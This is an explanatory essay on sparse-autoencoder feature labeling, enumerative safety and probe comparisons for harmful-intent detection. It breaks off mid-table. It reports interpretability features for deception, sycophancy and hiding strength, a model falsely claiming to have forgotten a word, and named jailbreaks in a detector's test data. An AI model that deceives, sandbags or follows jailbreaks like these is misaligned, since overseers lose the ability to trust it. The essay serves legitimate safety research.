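# Is it worth labeling sparse-autoencoder features when the features depend on the dictionary?

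## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its features get labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity from a few entries in a long list of learned directions. The list is the SAE's dictionary, and each entry is a feature. People or other language models read the texts that activate a feature and write a short label for it, such as "text in Arabic script". This is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal computations.

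### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer outputs a list of numbers called the activation. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal case in which each position in the list would encode exactly one concept, and a researcher could identify the concept by looking at the inputs that make the number at that position large. In many layers, each position corresponds to one neuron, so researchers first tried to label neurons.

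Most neurons are hard to label with a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations. Sharing neurons does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most texts, because two concepts that share neurons, such as Korean text and HTTP requests, then seldom appear together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies the effect in tiny artificial networks. It describes superposition as likely to occur in real models too,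 but expresses much less confidence that the detailed geometry will carry over.

Besides crowding, the training loss can also lead a neuron to respond to several kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on one kind only, the network predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on two kinds, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires on two kinds. Because of this argument and failed attempts to train networks whose neurons each respond to one thing, Bricken and colleagues chose to leave the network as it is and decompose its activations after training.

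### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder adds up the matching directions:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The activation $\mathbf{x}$ is a vector of $n$ numbers. The vector $\mathbf{f}$ has $M$ numbers, one per feature, where $M$ is the dictionary size (also called width) and is usually much larger than $n$. Multiplying the activation by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives one number per feature, and the bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each number up or down. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero and leaves none negative. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $\mathbf{d}_1$ to $\mathbf{d}_M$, are the directions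 that make up the dictionary. The vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Many papers call a dictionary entry a latent, to distinguish it from the concepts that the language model supposedly uses.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases over a large sample of activations (8 billion of them, in Bricken and colleagues' case) to make this loss small:

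$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, $S(\mathbf{f})$ measures how far $\mathbf{f}$ is from sparse, using either the sum of the feature activations (the L1 penalty) or the number of nonzero features (the L0 penalty). The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. With an L1 penalty, training could reduce the penalty without making $\mathbf{f}$ sparser by shrinking every feature activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, so researchers typically hold the directions at length 1.

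Suppose a sparse autoencoder has three features for activations made of two numbers. The feature directions are $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Each row of the encoder equals the matching direction, the encoder biases are −2.5, −2.5 and −0.2, and there is no decoder bias. For the activation $\mathbf{x} = (1, 2)$, the dot products with the encoder rows are 1, 2 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Adding the biases gives −1.5, −0.5 and 2.0. Setting the negative values to zero leaves $\mathbf{f} = (0, 0, 2)$, so the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20.

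But one unit of $\mathbf{d}_1$ plus two units of $\mathbf{d}_2$ describes the same activation exactly. With the L1 penalty, the loss is 0.20 + 2λ for the one-feature description and 3λ for the two-feature description. Training therefore favors one feature if λ is above 0.2 and two if it is below. The researcher's choice of λ determines which description is favored, even though the language model is the same in both cases.

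The loss also contains no term for meaning. It measures reconstruction error and penalizes active features, so whether people have a word for a direction doesn't affect it. The standard loss also doesn't measure how the language model's later layers use a direction, so Bricken and colleagues could use those later effects as a check. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one of their features is active. When they set that feature to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. The autoencoder's training never used this effect, so it is independent evidence that the feature has a role in the model and isn't just a pattern in the data.

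### What a person chooses before training

One choice is the function $\sigma$, and three versions of it matter for the results on size and seeds:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps everything else; Bricken and colleagues pair it with the L1 penalty.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models at OpenAI, keeps the k largest values for each token and needs no penalty, because k already fixes the count.
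- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs, gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero, and goes with the L0 penalty.

The toy case shows why researchers moved on from ReLU. The bias of −0.2 keeps the third feature at zero on a weak match such as (0.3, 0), where the test gives only 0.18, but it also lowers the strong match from 2.2 to 2.0. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.2 would still set the weak match to zero but leave the strong one at 2.2, reducing the squared error from 0.20 to 0.16. The L1 penalty lowers activations further because it depends on how large a feature's activation is as well as whether the feature is active.

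The other choices are numbers: the dictionary size, how many features may be active at once (set directly through k or indirectly through λ), and the seed, which fixes the random starting weights. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. For four selected layers of each model, it lists dictionaries of roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features, with about 10, 50 or 150 active per token, and extra seeds for one of the combinations. That makes up to twelve dictionaries for the same activations at one layer, not counting the extra seeds. The download page for one model, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends the two middle sizes. Gao and colleagues trained a much larger dictionary, with 16 million features, on GPT-4.

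Reconstruction quality can't determine which dictionary size is right, because a larger dictionary can reconstruct activations more easily. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction, but it would have no structure worth studying.

### Two measurements

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. To compute it, researchers divide the reconstruction's mean squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If the average activation in the toy case were (0, 0), that guess would have a squared error of 1² + 2² = 5 on the activation (1, 2), and the original reconstruction would explain 1 − 0.20/5, or 96%. In practice, researchers average the errors over many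 tokens. No feature, labeled or not, accounts for the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions agree:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In the toy dictionary, $\mathbf{d}_3$ has a similarity of 0.6 with $\mathbf{d}_1$ and 0.8 with $\mathbf{d}_2$. Researchers use this measure to decide whether a feature in one dictionary has a counterpart in another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as a match at 0.7 or above, which is an angle of about 45 degrees or less. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly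 always have a similarity close to 0, so they are unlikely to reach this threshold by chance.

### How a language model writes a label

A trained SAE gives each feature a number and a direction but no name. Automated labeling supplies the names, and it predates the current wave of SAEs. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, roughly as one would expect for polysemantic neurons, although OpenAI also found that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did.

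Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAEs. They first ran the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. Which features can be labeled depends partly on the text. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active on this sample, so there was nothing to base their labels on. On a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, 1% were never active.

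For each remaining feature they pick 40 examples of 32 tokens each, mark the tokens on which the feature is active, note how strongly, and ask a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) for a concise description of what the examples share. In a July 2024 post on an earlier version of the system, the research group EleutherAI gives a case in which the marked words are *over the moon*, *till the cows come home* and *than meets the eye*, which most readers would describe as "idioms".

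The label depends on which examples go into the prompt. Paulo and colleagues found that when the prompt contains only the strongest examples, the model writes a specific label that fits them well but misses the weaker cases. Examples from the whole range give broader coverage, but the label is sometimes vague. Strong and weak examples can differ greatly. For Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, 98% of tokens were Arabic script where the feature was strongly active, compared with 25% where it was barely active.

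The last step is to score the label. A language model uses the label to predict something about texts that weren't used to write it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines three common tests as follows.

In simulation, the scoring model gets the label and a text and predicts how active the feature is at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning chance.

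In detection, the scoring model gets whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. The score is the probability that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EleutherAI's version used 50 passages with the feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 20 random passages without it.

Fuzzing applies the same kind of test to individual tokens. The scoring model is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies each passage by whether the correct tokens are marked. EleutherAI built 70 such passages per feature, 50 with the correct tokens marked and 20 with the wrong ones marked.

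The tests detect different mistakes. For a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers many cases where the feature is inactive, and the label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". Simulation tends to give the broad label only a small penalty. A label that names the right tokens but the wrong contexts can do well at fuzzing and noticeably worse at detection, especially if the tokens are common, so Paulo and colleagues recommend running both. They estimate that simulation costs at least five times as much as either. Van der Ben and colleagues found that all of these scores shift with the choice of texts and examples.

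Some features need labels that describe their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe one that, when active, makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. To score such a label, they strengthen the feature while the model generates text, then measure whether that text increases the probability a scoring model assigns to the label.

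### How a person does the same job

People label features using a dashboard, a page that collects the evidence about one feature. The largest public collection of dashboards used in this debate is the website Neuronpedia, which in 2026 had them for more than 64 million features of Gemma 3 models, including features from transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that a dashboard shows the texts that activate the feature most strongly, basic statistics, and the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely as the model's next output. Visitors can use these to guess what the feature represents, type in a sentence to see whether the feature activates, and then add a label or vote on existing ones.

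Feature 20156 in a dictionary of 131,072 for Gemma 2 9B is fairly easy to label. Its Neuronpedia page shows that it raises the probability of "Dashboard", "dashboards" and similar tokens, and that it is active on 0.003% of tokens. It has two machine-written labels, "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" from one model and "dashboard" from another. Only the first label ties the feature to code, and a person could check whether that is right in a minute by seeing if the feature activates on a sentence about a car's dashboard.

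For a more careful judgment, Bricken and colleagues gave a human rater a rubric. The rater formed an interpretation from the examples and the promoted tokens, then gave up to 14 points in total for confidence in the interpretation, how well the active tokens fit it, how well the promoted tokens fit it, and how specific it was. The rater scored weak and strong activations separately to keep the strongest examples from inflating a feature's score. The rater also didn't know whether each item was an SAE feature or a neuron. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a guess. The work was slow and covered only 162 features and neurons.

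A feature's label applies to one index number in one SAE trained on one model. For example, "Dashboard" describes entry 20156 of a dictionary trained at a particular size from a particular seed. In a larger dictionary for the same language model, several narrower features may replace that entry, and a dictionary of the same size trained from another seed may contain no close match for it.

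## The case for labeling whole dictionaries

Some researchers have argued for labeling every entry in a dictionary, even though each label applies only to an entry in that dictionary. Their more ambitious reason is safety, since people could check a model for deception and other dangers if they had a complete list of what it represents. A more modest reason is that once someone has labeled a dictionary, other researchers can look up its features instead of finding and interpreting them again.

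### Enumerative safety

The plan to check a complete list of a model's features became known as enumerative safety. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes an investigator who would go through each feature and judge the model safe if every one is safe and desirable for the task. A feature that is harmful, or whose behavior is unknown, would count against the model. The paper traces the idea to Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition in toy networks.

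*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains why researchers at Anthropic wanted a complete list of a model's features. They would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie or never manipulate people. Ordinary testing can't support such a claim, because it measures average performance on a sample of inputs, and the dangerous input may be unlike any in the sample. A list of features might get around this by covering what the model can represent on any input. "Having a complete set of features might give one a hook to enumerate over," Olah wrote. Olah also called the idea vague and highly speculative, and thought it could work only if researchers solved both superposition and the problem of analyzing very large models.

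Any capable model would fail a check that only searched for a feature labeled "deception", because a model needs to represent deception to follow the plot of a spy novel or answer a question about fraud. The 2022 work therefore suggested a narrower claim, that features for deceptive behavior play no part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out some computation. For example, an investigator might try to show that a deception feature is involved when the model summarizes the novel but never when it reports on its own work. Labels would help the investigator find the feature, but the investigator would still have to trace its connections.

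In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave a more basic reason for wanting a list. The number of possible states of a network grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and they saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate" so many states without first breaking them into independent parts. Even if each of the 512 neurons in the layer they studied could only be on or off, the layer would have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible states. The dictionary they examined most closely has 4,096 features. To be useful, such a dictionary had to let them learn what activates each feature and how it affects later layers, and its features together had to account for a significant part of what the layer does. Researchers could then monitor a model for a particular feature or change its behavior in predictable ways.

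Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description. In January 2024, Anthropic's team wrote in its online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that it kept finding interpretable features but still had no clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found them all.

Anthropic's next large experiment made the hope look more practical. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released that March. They found features for security flaws in code, sycophantic praise, biological weapons, secrecy, and hiding one's strength while biding one's time. Several of these features changed the model's behavior in ways that matched their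 labels. For example, when the researchers raised the security-flaw feature to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a common security bug.

One experiment by Templeton and colleagues is especially good evidence for listing features before knowing which ones matter. They asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though it has no way of doing so. Among the features active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget information. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also worked. A researcher might have thought to look for the honesty feature, but the team remarks that it might not have predicted the role of the conflict feature.

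"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) describes features for betrayal and flattery as unsurprising in a model trained on countless human stories, and it doesn't show that any feature is useful for making models safer. It treats learning when such features activate as more important, for example which ones must be active for the model to give advice on making weapons. It also says that its dictionaries are likely "orders of magnitude short" of containing all the features. Finding every feature in every layer with its methods would have taken much more computing power than training the model itself, so a complete list would require much more efficient algorithms.

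### Labels as shared infrastructure

An incomplete list can still save researchers work. To find a direction for a concept, researchers usually collect texts with and without it, then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from activations. Each new concept needs a new set of texts. Templeton and colleagues argue that an SAE has to be trained only once to yield millions of directions, and that a researcher can then usually find the relevant one with a few well-chosen prompts. Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade Research, also expected a dictionary of all the features found in a model to speed up interpretability research.

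Whether sharing pays depends on how many people use the dictionary. If training and labeling it costs $D$, a probe costs $p$ and a lookup costs $s$, then sharing saves effort once the number of lookups $N$ is large enough that

$$N(p - s) > D.$$

A dictionary that thousands of researchers use could justify a large $D$, while one that a single team uses for one project might not.

Labels make lookups faster because a researcher can see what each active feature is about. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in the largest Claude dictionary include one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A researcher looking for the Golden Gate Bridge feature can pick it out by its label. The most active features often concern punctuation or grammar, so Templeton and colleagues also searched with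 sets of prompts, keeping features that were active on every relevant prompt and inactive on unrelated ones.

Labels also help researchers trace how a model reaches an answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how much removing each active feature reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects concerned Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The labels therefore reveal intermediate steps, such as California and the Lakers, that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Labeling only the most active features would have missed these steps, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the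 important features mostly described the input or the output and revealed no interesting steps in between.

They also compared features with probes in a few cases. They built each probe from the same handful of examples they had used to find a feature, subtracting the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and most of the directions failed to change the model's behavior as intended, even where the SAE feature had worked. This favors a dictionary when only a few examples are available. We can't infer from it how a feature compares with a probe trained on a large, carefully built set, and the researchers left open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

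A probe also requires someone to guess the right concept in advance. Templeton and colleagues give the example of Othello-GPT, a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that represented whether a given square held a black or white piece. The network instead represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Training an SAE wouldn't have required an assumption about colors.

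Other people can reuse labels for purposes the original labelers never planned. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) presents a method for training models to refuse harmful instructions. The researchers chose relevant features by having a language model read the labels on Neuronpedia and pick out those related to deception, privacy leaks, dangerous advice and similar topics. This let them select more features than they could have inspected by hand. But because the language model relied on the labels, a wrong one could put an irrelevant feature into the training method or leave a relevant one out.

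### Neuronpedia: from a game to a database

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Its founder, Johnny Lin, experimented with crowdsourcing. He hoped to use human labels, with scores from a language model, to train models that could label neurons accurately (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*).

The experiment became a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players saw the texts that most strongly activated a neuron, then voted for an existing label or wrote a new one. Lin imagined millions of people playing every day, as they do with crosswords. Scoring a label cost about $0.24, which Lin paid personally, so at first each player could submit only three labels a day.

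Lin also published a list of ways the project could fail. Some are risks for any game or startup, such as too little interest, a dull or buggy game, too much spam, or running out of money. AI companies might also use copyright law to shut it down. The scientific risks are that neurons might be the wrong unit, that even the best human labels might be poor, and that the scoring method might be bad and impossible to improve. Lin also worried that the effort might be too slow to stop AI systems with harmful goals.

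Players almost immediately questioned whether neurons were the right unit to label. One asked for a button to mark a neuron as a "polysemantic mess", and others suggested labeling directions instead. Before the public release, Lin added about 3,000 SAE features from the researchers Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart.

During the beta period, the volunteers wrote more than 3,000 labels, and over half scored higher than GPT-4's on OpenAI's simulation metric. By the time the game closed, they had written more than 10,000, with about half scoring higher than GPT-4's. However, the comparison favored the volunteers. They could see existing labels and vote for one or skip the neuron, so they had most reason to write a label when they thought they could improve on the existing ones. The metric's leniency toward broad labels also affected the scores. For a neuron active on "cat" after a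 color, the label "the word 'cat'" often scored higher than one that mentioned the color.

The bigger difficulty was scale. Even if each of those 10,000 labels had described a different neuron, they would have covered only about 3% as many neurons as OpenAI labeled with GPT-4. SAEs made the problem worse because a dictionary can have millions of features, and Paulo and colleagues consider it infeasible for people to interpret each one.

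Lin closed the game in early 2024 after concluding that it served only one part of one research question. Under the direction of the researcher Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia became a platform for people working with SAEs. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes a site that hosted features and dashboards and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write the labels. The post calls automated labeling imperfect but a useful start. By March 2025, Neuronpedia's public data included more than 50 million labels across 11 models, about 5,000 times as many as players had written.

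More recently, Neuronpedia has returned to neurons. A November 9, 2026 headline on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists 8.6 million neurons for nine models and 1.3 million "Community Explanations". The headline doesn't identify who wrote them, and community members can contribute labels written by a language model, so the total isn't evidence that volunteers wrote them all by hand. Even if each explanation described a different neuron, they would cover only about 15% of the neurons.

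Neurons are part of the language model itself, so everyone who downloads the model gets the same ones, and each label keeps referring to the same neuron no matter how many SAEs people train. But many neurons are polysemantic, so no short label describes them well.

### What each argument requires

Enumerative safety requires a complete list of features, because the missing feature might be the dangerous one. The list must also be stable, because if a second training run produces different features, the first list could lack a dangerous one because of its random seed.

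The features must be indivisible too. Suppose a small dictionary has a feature labeled "negotiation", and a larger one replaces it with separate features for honest bargaining and for bluffing. Someone checking the small dictionary would see only the harmless label. Researchers call a unique, complete and indivisible set of features "canonical units".

Finally, the labels must be accurate, since the person checking the list relies on them. If 99% of the labels in a dictionary of 1 million features were right, 10,000 would still be wrong, and the checker wouldn't know which.

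Bricken and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that there might be no correct number of features. They also considered the possibility that there is a true number, but a dictionary of the wrong size still shows the true features at a coarser or finer resolution. Such a dictionary would be good enough for much research, but it wouldn't justify a claim that a model will never deceive anyone.

Shared labels can be useful even if they fully meet none of these conditions, as long as researchers use the same published dictionary. Entry 20156 in that dictionary stays the same even if another training run would produce something else. If a researcher searches for a concept and finds no feature, they can train a probe instead, though the failed search doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. If a concept is spread over several narrow features, the researcher has to find and combine them. A wrong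 label wastes time, but researchers can often catch it by typing a few new sentences into the dashboard.

The modest argument holds only if enough people use a dictionary before they move on to another language model, which will need its own dictionary and labels. Olah hoped that many features would recur across models, so that work on one model would help with the next. According to an earlier essay that Olah quotes, if most features don't recur, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

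## The case for moving effort away from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would deprioritize fundamental research on SAEs. The team had invested heavily in the method, developing the JumpReLU SAE and publishing Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. In the announcement, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAE features had performed worse than linear probes on a task where the team expected them to have an advantage. They also speculated that the field was putting too much work into SAEs.

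Their argument is about features and mentions labels only in passing. But it weakens the case for labels as shared infrastructure, because looking up a labeled feature saves no effort if a probe takes little effort to train and works better.

### Judging a tool by what it can do today

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check a dictionary against. Researchers had mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were clearly far from finding a canonical set of concepts, and they weren't sure that such a set exists. But even an approximate description might help people find out why a model misbehaves, or whether it is only pretending to share its developers' goals.

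So they looked for a practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs are going to help with such hard problems later, SAEs should already let people do something they couldn't easily do before. The test had to be a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, with an objective score and a well-built standard method to compare against. If an SAE came close to the standard method's score while working differently, that would be a sign that SAEs were worth improving.

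The weakness in this reasoning is that a tool can fail every test because of one fixable defect, and Smith and colleagues concede that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Today's failures are therefore better evidence about where to put the next year's work than about what SAEs could ever do.

### Detecting harmful intent

The detectors had to decide whether a user's prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B asked for something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even if it contained a jailbreak (wording designed to get past the model's safeguards) and the model complied. The researchers trained the detectors on one collection of prompts and tested them on another, which they call out-of-distribution testing.

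They expected features to do well on the second collection. A probe limited to a few features, such as ones for violence or danger, should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts than a linear probe that uses every number in the activation.

| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
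| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role play, a "cocky genius" persona, a machine-generated suffix | "Evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Harmless uses of harmful text | Count its words; ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms for its key words |
| Number of prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

Harmless prompts that contain alarming words make the task harder. For example, a user might ask how many words there are in a request for bomb-making instructions. The answer helps nobody build a bomb, but a detector that reacts only to the words will flag the prompt as harmful.

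Smith and colleagues report the linear probe's AUROC, the same kind of ranking score as in the detection test for labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At layer 20 of the model, the probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 out of distribution.

No single feature in the original dictionaries could fit even the training prompts. The team then let the probe combine k features, with k from 2 to 50, and tried two ways of choosing them, which gave similar results. They report two different figures for how many features a probe needs, perhaps because the standards of success differ. The summary gives about 20 as the number needed to fit the training set, while the detailed results describe 5 or more as enough to close most of the gap with the linear probe. On either figure, the dictionary has no single entry for "harmful intent" that a person could find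 and label.

The summary and the detailed results agree on the finding that mattered most to the team. With enough features, the SAE probes did almost perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks, while the linear probe did well on both, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

One possible reason the SAE features did worse than the linear probe was that the dictionaries were trained on too little conversation. Gemma Scope's SAEs for chat models were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own replies. So the team trained new SAEs on chat data and also finetuned the existing ones by training them further on chats. Both approaches helped about equally. The best single feature improved significantly and came close to the linear probe in some cases, but finetuning closed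 only about half the gap overall. Adding the detector's own training prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference. Finetuning also alters features, so a label written for the original dictionary may no longer fit.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and guess that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Probes trained on its reconstructions did do slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as real signs of harm, in which case a probe limited to a few features would be no more likely to use the real signs. By the end, the team was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

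A commenter on the announcement by Smith and colleagues goes further and calls the comparison unfair. The researchers started with a human concept and thousands of labeled examples, which is what linear probes are designed for. An SAE learns without labels, and its features contain less information than the activations. Suppose the model uses its own concept, "schmarmful", which nearly always coincides with what people call harmful. An SAE that found this concept would have correctly identified one of the model's concepts, but would still do worse than the probe. As a fairer test, the commenter proposed predicting the model's own behavior, such as whether it is about to refuse.

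This is a good objection to the claim that SAEs fail to find the model's concepts, which the experiment can't establish. It is weaker against the practical claim, because a company that wants to catch harmful prompts needs a detector for harm as people define it, and the linear probe provides one.

The SAE also helped the linear probe succeed. In an early version of the training data, the researchers noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final experiment, so the linear probe could no longer learn to detect punctuation instead of harm. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand.

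### 113 more datasets

Smith and colleagues' probing result covers only one task, and they describe it as disheartening but not enough to change course by itself. They also gave weight to several other negative results. The broadest comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which isn't fully independent evidence because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

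Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on those features. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B.

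Someone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best one will sometimes beat a standard method by luck. To avoid this, the researchers imagined a practitioner who has five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression (a linear probe) to a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and applies it to test data. The researchers then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would raise the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have fallen slightly.

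The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they thought might favor features. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement on average at any setting. When the researchers changed the test data in eight tasks, for example by translating it, the SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression.

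One of these failures shows that an accurate label can still mislead. The SAE probe could rely on a feature with the machine-written label "mentions of living rooms" to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The feature alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it isn't active on the French phrase, which a user couldn't tell from the label.

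These probes did not perform much better with a dictionary of 1 million features than with one of 16,000, so for known concepts there is little to gain from labeling the larger dictionary.

An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. It used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they applied the Anthropic approach to 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a probe that could use every token to the standard methods, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

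Features did help the researchers find errors in their data. One feature, which seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, kept disagreeing with a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical but labeled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels in the dataset at 25%. On the mislabeled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the researchers later found that checking where logistic regression disagreed with the dataset also revealed the errors.

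They acknowledge two remaining advantages of SAEs. Neuronpedia already has dashboards and labels, so a researcher can read about a feature without building anything. An SAE also splits a signal into several features that a person can examine separately, while a probe gives one direction that may mix them. They also point out that probing is only a stand-in for usefulness, and that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage.

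### Steering, and the labels behind a bad score

Steering means changing a model's activations to make it write about a concept or behave in a certain way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

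Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in text, again using AUROC. These are the averages for some of them:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the model what to do in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
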